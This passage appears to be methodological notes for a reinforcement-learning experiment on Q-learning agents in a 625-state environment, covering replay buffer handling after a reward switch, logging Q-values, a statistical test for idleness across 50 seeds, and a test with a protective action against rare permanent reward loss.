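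Old rewards in the replay buffer could spoil the result, so the buffer has to be emptied at the switch. Otherwise, half of a million-step buffer would still hold old rewards 500,000 steps later. An action that ends the run could also spoil the result, because actions that avoid the ending would be worth more, so no action should end it.

After each update, the program would record all five Q-values in each of the 625 states. These give the learned gap, the greedy action and whether that action has just changed. In a separate log, the program would count the actions the agent takes with ε set to 0. The frozen copy's greedy action should never change in any state, and its action counts would show how much behavior comes from the earlier training alone.

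To test for idleness, the experimenter could train 50 agents from different random seeds and count how many saturated copies stay put more often than they take any other action. If each of the five actions were equally likely to be the most frequent, staying put would be the most frequent in about 10 of the 50 copies, and in 20 or more only about once in 1,000 experiments. Repeating the test with the actions listed in a different order would show whether the tie-breaking rule was responsible.

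An experimenter could use the conditional copy to test the reply by adding an action that prevents a rare, permanent loss of reward, and varying the probability of that loss so that the true gap between action values ranges from 1 down to 0.0001. The experimenter could then compare the smallest gap at which the agents still reliably took the protective action with the errors in their learned Q-values.
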